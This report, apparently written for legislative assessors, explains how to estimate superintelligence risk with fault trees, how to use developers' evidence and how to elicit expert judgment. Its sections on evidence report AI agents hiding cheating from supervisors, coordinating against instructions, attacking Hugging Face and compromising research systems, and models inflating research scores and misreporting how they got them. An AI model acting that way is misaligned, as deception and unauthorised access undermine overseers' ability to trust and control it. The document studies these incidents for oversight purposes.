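An assessor also needs to know which events can be studied, so it helps to separate claims that can be measured now from those that depend on extending a trend and those for which there are no data.

| Event | Best evidence in late 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving superintelligence is possible | Theoretical argument | No data |
| Somebody builds it | Growth in what AI systems can do | Trend |
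| Containment fails | Tests of whether current systems deceive people or escape | Measurable for current systems |
| People fail to give it safe goals | Tests of how current systems behave | Measurable for current systems |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | Theoretical argument | No data |
| Nobody deters it | Theoretical argument | No data |

The measurable events can be measured only in systems that exist. A test can show whether a current model escapes from a locked-down computer, but a claim about whether next year's model would escape depends on extrapolating a trend, and nobody has data on a superintelligent one. An assessor should therefore divide containment again, into a part about current systems and a part about much stronger ones, so that good evidence about current systems does not make guesses about stronger ones seem better supported than they are.

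Trends are also difficult to extrapolate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. The figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037. All of them were extending the same measurements, and the jump in May makes the later dates look doubtful.

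Claims can move between groups as technology changes. In 2017 nobody could usefully test whether an AI weaker than humans would deceive people, so Baum and colleagues had to reason from what they knew. They gave Goertzel's view a weight of 0.9, partly because AI could already recognise faces but was "nowhere near capable of outwitting humans with a web of lies".

By 2026 evaluators could look for deception directly. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke the company's restrictions that year tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. This weakens the 2017 argument, because systems far from able to take over the world did try to deceive the people in charge of them. It also partly supports Goertzel, since OpenAI did find out, though slowly. But hiding misconduct in one exercise is much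 easier than faking good values for years. The record is also biased, because it leaves out any deception that went undetected.

An assessor might reasonably lower the weight on Goertzel's view of containment from 0.9 to 0.5. The first factor becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55, and the total becomes 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.27.

That is a small change for evidence that seems important, because Baum and colleagues put the two men's containment probabilities only 0.1 apart. They thought spotting bad values was just one influence on containment, along with others such as how fast the AI improves. Someone who thinks early deception matters more should change the probabilities as well as the weight. If containment would fail 90 percent of the time under Bostrom's view, giving the two men's views equal weight on that event would produce a total of 0.35.

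### How a fault tree can mislead

A fault tree includes only the routes to disaster that people have thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most failures in advance, which is much harder for AI systems that do many kinds of work in open-ended settings. The 2017 tree has only one route, in which one AI improves itself and takes over. It leaves out a terrorist using a weaker AI to design a pathogen, although Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity before it reaches general intelligence. If an independent route had a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, the total would rise from 0.25 to 1 − (0.75 × 0.9), or about 0.33. Leaving out a route makes the total too low, but treating uncertain events as certain makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger here.

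The multiplication also gives the wrong answer when one event affects another, as when a storm cuts off the power. If severe storms do this half the time, the pump's chance of failing during one is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55 percent, and the chance of a flood is 5.5 percent, nearly three times the original answer.

AI confinement has the same problem. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it harder for the AI to gain power, but Baum and colleagues note that it may also make it harder for the AI to learn human values from people. Bostrom favoured strict isolation and Goertzel favoured openness, partly because they were worried about different events in the tree. Suppose strict confinement cut the chance of containment failing from 0.51 to 0.3 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.9. The product of the two would fall only from 0.28 to 0.27. A legislator who saw only the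 containment figure would think confinement had removed two-fifths of the risk.

An assessor can avoid this error by asking for each probability on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. This also guards against a sceptic making almost any story look unlikely just by cutting it into enough steps. Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each, for example, multiply to 35 percent. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which events affect which others. These are more realistic than a simple tree, but they need many more probabilities, and experts find it difficult to supply good ones.

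The precision of the result can mislead too. An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), describes a 2023 survey by the institute in which the format of a question changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples of other rare events for comparison. A fault tree does not remove this problem, because somebody still has to estimate the probability of each event.

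Baum and colleagues thought the details of their analysis were more useful than the total. Even a range of 10 to 51 percent would summarize their tree too precisely, because three of its six probabilities are placeholders. An assessor could still publish such a tree without the total, giving a range and the type of evidence for each event.

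## Using developers' evidence without adopting their framing

Developers hold most of the evidence on the measurable parts of the question. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities under the company's own safety rules. It moved work on the model to more secure systems. A legislature's staff could not have tested Astra themselves then, because OpenAI did not release it to the public until 3 September. They could read about the finding three days after the release in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The view inside OpenAI".

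Developers also keep records of how their agents behave in daily use, and they employ many of the people who can explain those records. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, observe that policymakers often defer to an overlapping group of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. Fisher and Severini see practical reasons for this, since regulation needs the companies' cooperation. But they argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely about how technologies have developed in the past, and that programmers have no special authority on that history.

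An assessor therefore has to use evidence from companies that, like the missile defence programme office, argue for going ahead. Even if every figure is accurate, the assessor may adopt the companies' framing, meaning the definitions, comparisons and questions that shape a conclusion before anyone weighs the evidence.

### How the framing gets in

Assessors can most easily adopt a developer's framing by accepting its definitions. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it reported that it had one. The company had set the goal, written the definition and taken the measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how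 much help it may have. In more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. The label is not absurd, since human interns need help too, but an assessor who writes that OpenAI has built a research intern has accepted the company's judgement as well as its data.

The industry's vocabulary also changes. OpenAI presented the intern as progress towards recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) explains as using AI models to design and build more capable ones with little human intervention. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this OpenAI's "new AGI". An assessor who adopts the new terms each year may find it hard to check whether earlier promises came true.

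Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, raise a similar problem. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic cites an Anthropic model's score of 93.9 percent on a test of fixing faults in real software, and concludes that AI can now automate a major component of AI research. That is plausible for coding, but the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that such tests cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. High scores also do not always carry over to ordinary work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

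Developers' own data sometimes show less AI capability than projections from benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI was projected to complete, based on benchmarks, with internal records from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's records showed and 41 times as long as Google's. An assessor who discounted all evidence from developers would have missed these lower figures.

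Readers can also mistake a measure of effort for a measure of results. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company had not shown that the agents produced 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI had more computing power than before, which would have raised the number anyway.

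Framing also enters less visibly, through people and money. A panel made up entirely of AI engineers would share many of the industry's assumptions even if none of them owned shares, and the backgrounds of the staff who choose the panel can matter too. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that a fellowship run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but not that the fellow changed any policy. The paper also reports that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems follow human intentions. Open Philanthropy is not a developer, but spending on that scale influences which subjects have experts an assessor can consult.

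Confidentiality agreements give an assessor access to more evidence but limit what it can publish. The risk of a misleading report is greatest when the developer decides what to release after seeing the findings, because it can approve the reassuring results and withhold the rest. An assessor should agree with the developer in advance on who may remove material and on what grounds, and should keep the right to report that something has been left out.

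The assumption that development will go ahead is harder to spot, because it can be built into the question a committee asks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A committee that asks how the government should prepare for one is treating the company's plan as a forecast. Fisher and Severini add that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, since a company that thinks somebody will build transformative AI has a reason to build it first.

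OpenAI's own experience shows that the pace of development is partly a choice. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research systems, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The same report shows that a partial slowdown can shift computing power to other models. When new restrictions cut the computing power going to Astra-class models by 59.2 percent in a week, other models' use rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the cut. That shift is relevant to any proposal to pause only the most capable systems.

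### Do developers play the danger down or talk it up?

Developers have a reason to play down danger, because an alarmed legislature might restrict them. People who suspect them of this can point to July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, when people had previously believed it was one or two. After OpenAI published its own findings, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed some things.

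In the companies' defence, the early count of agents may have been low because OpenAI was still investigating when METR arrived and did not yet know the full number. OpenAI has also published a good deal that makes it look bad. It wrote in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the law should require companies to track their progress towards it in public. These disclosures are good evidence that developers do not deny the danger altogether, but they do less to answer the suspicion that developers withhold particular facts. A company also gives up little by supporting a disclosure rule that it already follows.

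Loi and colleagues make nearly the opposite accusation on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They think talk of superintelligence is itself the industry's framing. They argue that it makes the companies look as though they control humanity's future and costs them nothing now, since profits will continue if AI stays controllable and won't matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile the companies face fewer questions about discrimination, energy use or the conditions of the workers who help to train AI. Grba (2025) is harsher, arguing in *Insidious Imaginaries* that "corporate-leaning institutes" that study AI hazards help the industry to spread speculation.

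Some scholars of technology assessment agree with much of this. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and finds many bold claims with little support and hardly any discussion of politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. It calls for attention to move from the worst imaginable consequences to how society already depends on AI.

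However, a claim that suits a company can still be true. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress that policy discussions often treat human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Fear of superintelligence has also led to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop the companies' most ambitious work and could send people to prison, so the subject looks less comfortable for business than it did when Loi and colleagues wrote, a year before the bill. The July attack was a present harm that also bears on whether people can control stronger systems. Bareis and colleagues could not have considered it, because they searched for papers in September 2024. They also searched only for journal papers in two academic databases, so they missed company reports and preprints, where much of the technical research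 appears.

Loi and colleagues object in particular to arguments that multiply a 1 percent chance of extinction by endless future generations, because the result outweighs any present harm. But the argument for studying superintelligence doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people alive today means 80 million expected deaths. The disagreement is then over whether the 1 percent means anything. Loi and colleagues are right that it is a personal judgement that can look like data, but a legislature that ignores a risk is also making a judgement about how likely it is.

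These accusations make it hard to know when a company is being candid, because an admission of danger looks honest to people who suspect a cover-up and like advertising to people who suspect hype. The investor Marc Andreessen has suggested another motive, that some chief executives want regulation to protect them from new competitors. An assessor can learn more by asking whether an outsider could check the statement and whether the company lost anything by acting on it. A warning that AI might one day end the world fails both tests, whereas a two-week pause in training is expensive and someone with access to the records could confirm it.

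AlgorithmWatch's criticism is useful even to an assessor who thinks the danger is real. It is a reason to list the present harms that a study of superintelligence leaves out, and to treat the decision to build such a system as a question for the legislature.

### Comparing OpenAI's 46 percent with Epoch AI's 15 percent

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, subtitled "The jagged frontier". OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75 percent of the time at writing code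 for inference, which means running finished models for users.

Six weeks earlier, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had described a much harder test at Epoch AI. They asked two models to invent a training method that worked as well as one from a recent paper neither model had seen. In the human researchers' method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a method that did not improve performance.

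Both models also overstated their results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Similarly, a fair die averages 3.5 per roll, but the best of ten rolls averages 5.8. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

| | OpenAI | Owen and Bye |
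|---|---|---|
| What the agents had to do | Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them at work | Invent a training method and show that it works |
| Who judged the results | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| What the percentage means | Share of tasks completed | Share of one human method's gain |
| Result | 46 percent | 15 percent for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |

The percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake, and the difference between them is not a contradiction. A kitchen assistant might complete 46 percent of the jobs a chef assigns and still be unable to invent a dish good enough for the menu.

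OpenAI's figure depends on which tasks its researchers give to agents. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents would succeed at 52 percent overall at the reported rates. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the total would rise to 65.5 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report noted an increase in monitoring, which could explain some of the rise since March. But it also found that researchers were delegating more ambitious work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

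For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. An assessor should also ask whether OpenAI did the same for the November figure, and how many tasks it left out. If 200 of every 1,000 tasks had been uncertain, a 46 percent success rate on the other 800 would mean 368 successes. The rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 37 percent, if every uncertain task had failed, to 57 percent, if every one had succeeded. Epoch found that models oversell their work, which is another reason to check an AI marker's decisions. If OpenAI let an assessor pick 200 tasks at random for human experts to mark, the sampling error would be only about 7 percentage points either way.

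Epoch's test has weaknesses too. It compared the models with a single successful paper, which a competent human researcher might also fail to match on demand. The 15 percent figure also depended on a scoring decision. Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain on a generous reading, but Owen and Bye reduced the figure because its method slowed training. Both models were also older than some that OpenAI's staff had in October. Newer models came closer, but the human paper was probably in their training data, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented the method.

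An assessor could responsibly report one leading developer's estimate that, by late 2026, its agents were completing nearly half of a certain class of short research tasks without help. The assessor could add that in one independent test, two models failed to produce an advance comparable to a recent human one and gave misleading accounts of what they had done. Neither result supports the claim that AI does half of AI research or that AI cannot do research, and neither measures how much faster the whole field is moving.

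The conclusion would also need a date. Owen and Bye called recent progress "exceptionally fast" even though the models had failed their test. METR's evaluators reached a similar view in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### What outsiders can check

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside researchers study how its agents had behaved. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, worked on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their visit in unusual detail.

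OpenAI chose the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing a repeat, all of which a legislator would probably want to know about. The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after they raised questions about the data, making six days in all. On the second return visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

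METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in public, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. METR's team also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

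Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they were conscious their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The disclosure is admirable, and it also shows why a voluntary arrangement is weaker than a legal right of entry, under which inspectors don't depend on the developer to invite them back.

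Contact with outsiders was also at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October the company cited a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not explain exactly what they had done.

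The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI could still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the company's statements about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

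It is unclear from these public accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information, and it can also use confidentiality rules against awkward employees. An assessor should report both accounts and ask OpenAI in writing what its staff may tell an outside evaluator. Whatever the answer, other employees now have a reason to be careful. If an assessor can interview them only with the company's permission, the assessor should disclose this in the report, because they may leave out what matters most.

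### Checks for someone reading the assessment

A reader can start with the list of interests, which should cover employers, shares, grants, free use of models and any need for the developer's future cooperation. A statement that covered only payments would have missed the pressure that Wijk and colleagues thought had affected their judgement. Disclosure lets the reader look harder at the findings where a bias would matter, though it doesn't remove the bias.

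The main findings should also appear under at least one definition that the developer did not choose. By OpenAI's definition, it had an AI research intern by September 2026. If an intern must complete most two-to-four-hour tasks without help, OpenAI fell just short in October, at 46 percent. If the test is whether agents work more hours than people, OpenAI passed it during the summer. Because the answer changes with the definition even though all the data come from OpenAI, readers should trust the measurements more than the label.

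Independent repetition is harder to get. Other groups can repeat Epoch's kind of test with a different human paper, and Epoch plans to expand the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the 46 percent calculation without the company's task records. Similar figures from Google would help, although two developers could make the same mistake. An assessment should therefore state whether somebody independent has reproduced each important number, checked a sample of it or only read it.

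Finally, the report should list what the assessor requested from each developer, what the developer provided and what it refused. The Office of Technology Assessment did a little of this with its requests for studies of space mines. For OpenAI's figure, the requests might include the number of uncertain tasks, the success rate for each model and a random sample for human marking. The list should include the requests that the developer granted, because a short list of refusals could otherwise mean either that the developer cooperated or that the assessor asked for almost nothing.

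## Choosing experts and recording their judgments

Some branches of a fault tree have no data, so an assessor has to ask people for the probabilities. Legislatures usually consult people by inviting a few witnesses who disagree. For example, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) is the transcript of a session that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held on 17 December 2025 with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI's effects on work and education. A member asked how concerned they were about superintelligent AI on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said "Eleven". Mollick said he was "a four or a five" and then settled on five. Yampolskiy later said that their average was "around eight".

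It is unclear what the eight measures. The scale had no units and no time limit, so two people who both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent could reasonably answer three and nine. Mollick's five also combined his doubt that anyone would develop superintelligence, the size of the harm if someone did, and the fact that many people who study the subject are very worried. He gave it after hearing Yampolskiy's eleven, which may have raised his answer. Two witnesses were also too few to show the committee whether most researchers were closer to five or to eleven.

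Hearings are still useful, because members can press a witness for reasons in public. Agreement between opponents is also informative. Both professors, for example, thought it was a mistake to trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. But the session produced no usable estimate of the danger. Mollick told the committee he had no way to measure the risk from massively destructive systems.

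Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting experts' judgments as numbers with ranges, designed to reduce known biases. Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model are well-known versions.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and invite them to revise their answers. They usually repeat this at least once. Because of the anonymity, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and people can change their minds without embarrassment. An expert who misread a question will probably notice that their answer is far from everyone else's.

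A Delphi study can force experts to agree if its organisers treat agreement as the goal, and the method has a reputation for this. A medical study, *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, describes it as a way of eliminating uncertainty by forcing participants to agree. But organisers can also publish the disagreement that remains, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries.

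The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts took part in all three. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The questionnaire covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters for each risk ranged from 34 to 163. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice for each risk, once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

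With no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 21 percent for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, both fell to 12 percent. The estimate for AI systems that act against human goals, the risk closest to the usual fear about superintelligence, fell from about 17 percent to 9. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

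Catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a total surveillance state, so 21.5 percent is not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as though they were independent, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and nobody asked the experts for the combined chance. That calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85 percent (1 − 0.9^18) or higher.

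After three rounds, typical estimates of harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI acting against human goals), dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases can guide an estimate. One participant wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals, while others thought misalignment could do catastrophic damage quickly. Some of the disagreement about AI welfare came from the questionnaire. Its scale described harm to people and institutions, so experts had to guess how to score harm to an AI.

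### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, developed from Delphi and adds a discussion. Experts first look into a question on their own and give a private estimate. A facilitator then shows each group its members' answers, without names, and asks the members to compare evidence and clarify what the question means. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, which doesn't have to agree with anyone else's, and an analyst averages the results.

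For each quantity, experts answer four questions. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, put them in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Suppose an assessor asks in what percentage of test runs next year's leading AI agent will hide a mistake from its supervisors. An expert gives a lowest value of 2 percent, a highest of 20 percent and a best estimate of 5 percent, and is 60 percent confident that the range holds the truth. Other experts will have chosen other levels of confidence, so the analyst converts every range to the same level, here 80 percent. The distance from the best estimate to each end grows by 80/60:

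- Lower end: 5 − (5 − 2) × 80/60 = 1 percent
- Upper end: 5 + (20 − 5) × 80/60 = 25 percent

The expert sees the new range of 1 to 25 percent and can change it in the second round. Experts choose their own confidence level, which the analyst then converts, because earlier research found that choosing the level makes them less overconfident. The conversion is only a convenience, and it can produce impossible values. If the expert's lowest value had been 1 percent, the new lower end would have been −0.3 percent, and the analyst would have had to raise it to zero.

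An assessor could ask the same four questions about the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, but the answers would be harder to interpret. Someone can eventually count how often next year's agent hid its mistakes, but for a single catastrophe, people can observe only whether it happens, not how probable it was. It is therefore unclear what an expert's 60 percent confidence in an estimate of that probability would mean.

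Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on the Great Barrier Reef, where they could check most answers within months. They divided 76 people into eight groups and asked about 14 quantities, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. Discussion helped participants correct some large errors. One participant corrected an answer of 60 starfish per two-minute survey to 0.6, which was much closer to the real figure of 0.14.

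People who changed a best estimate typically made it more accurate about two-thirds of the time. By the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals, and the typical group's 80 percent ranges contained the true value 77 percent of the time. Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. The exercise took five weeks by email, and combining all 58 people who finished worked no better than a typical group of five to nine, so a legislature's staff could manage something on that scale.

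### Cooke's classical model

Averaging gives a careful expert and an overconfident one the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, instead weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn.

For each test question, an expert gives three numbers. The true answer should have a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest. The three numbers create four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the answers to 20 test questions.

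Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. An expert's weight, before the analyst scales all the weights to add up to 1, is:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 if C < α

C is calibration, or how closely the expert's stated probabilities match how often the true answers fell in the corresponding ranges. I is informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is C multiplied by I, or zero if C is below the cut-off α. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

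To find C, the analyst calculates T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p), summed over the four bins. N is the number of test questions, p is the share of answers that should fall in a bin, and s is the share that did. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least that large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. I, the informativeness score, is the average over the questions of Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the full range of everyone's answers that a bin covers. Without this score, an expert could safely predict that next year's test score will be between 0 and 100 percent.

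| | True answers in the four bins | C | I | C × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2 | 0.00028 |

In this invented example, Expert B is twice as informative as Expert A, but half of the true answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have held 90 percent of them. Even if B passes the cut-off, A gets more than 99.9 percent of the weight. Informativeness seldom makes up for poor calibration. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a factor of two is already a very noticeable difference in informativeness scores, whereas calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands.

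Ten questions are probably too few for the test, according to an estimate cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which would be a particular problem for AI. If all the questions are about AI progress and progress suddenly speeds up, that one surprise can make an expert get many of them wrong, and the formula counts these as separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have failed 5 percent of perfectly calibrated experts failed up to 68 percent. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

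Some of the early evidence for Cooke's method was circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that a comparison with simple averaging used the same test questions to set the experts' weights and to judge the results, so it did not test the method independently. Hemming and colleagues cite a later review of 73 studies as evidence that weighting experts by performance can improve group judgments.

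Suitable test questions about superintelligence are hard to find. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that somebody will know later. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that it should also be closely related to the question the assessor cares about. An assessor can find questions about AI that will be answered within a year, but an expert who predicts next year's AI test scores well may still not know whether people could contain a much stronger system.

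Past forecasts can also help, but few have been resolved, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. Mollick gave the committee one example. In 2022 a group of the best forecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and insiders put it at 8 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. We can't tell from this one result whether either group had bad judgment or bad luck, because someone who gives a 2.3 percent chance to many different events should see about one in 43 of them happen.

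### How wording changes the answers

None of these procedures can fix a badly worded question. The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced estimates of 2047 for automating every task, which it called "high-level machine intelligence", and 2116 for automating every occupation, which it called "full automation of labour". Sarma and colleagues add that the first estimate was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before and the second was 48 years earlier, so a journalist could report either figure as the change in expert opinion. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can shift the date by 10 to 15 years.

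Researchers can also ask experts one question and report the answers as if they had asked another. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 experts. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

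The share of votes an outcome is expected to get is different from the probability that it will happen. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, and so thinks the chance of rapid progress is close to zero, would still answer 23 percent if they expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and announcement within weeks. It had asked about votes because nobody can measure "rapid progress" exactly, while the panel's vote in 2030 gives people something definite to predict.

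The descriptions also caused trouble. One critic thought the slow scenario, in which AI could do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs, already amounted to artificial general intelligence or nearly so. Some people thought the scenario had already happened. Two panelists could therefore mean very different things by the same answer.

An assessor can catch some of these problems by trying the questions on a few people who think aloud as they answer. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts, then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year. Printing the exact question beside each result would also let readers catch errors like the institute's.

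### Who counts as an expert

In most fields, an assessor can consult people who have worked with the thing being assessed. Jiang and colleagues, who write about trials of treatments for rare diseases, recommend asking doctors to estimate the effects only of treatments they have used, and starting from a neutral assumption about the new one. By that standard, nobody is qualified to give a probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, because nobody has experience with it.

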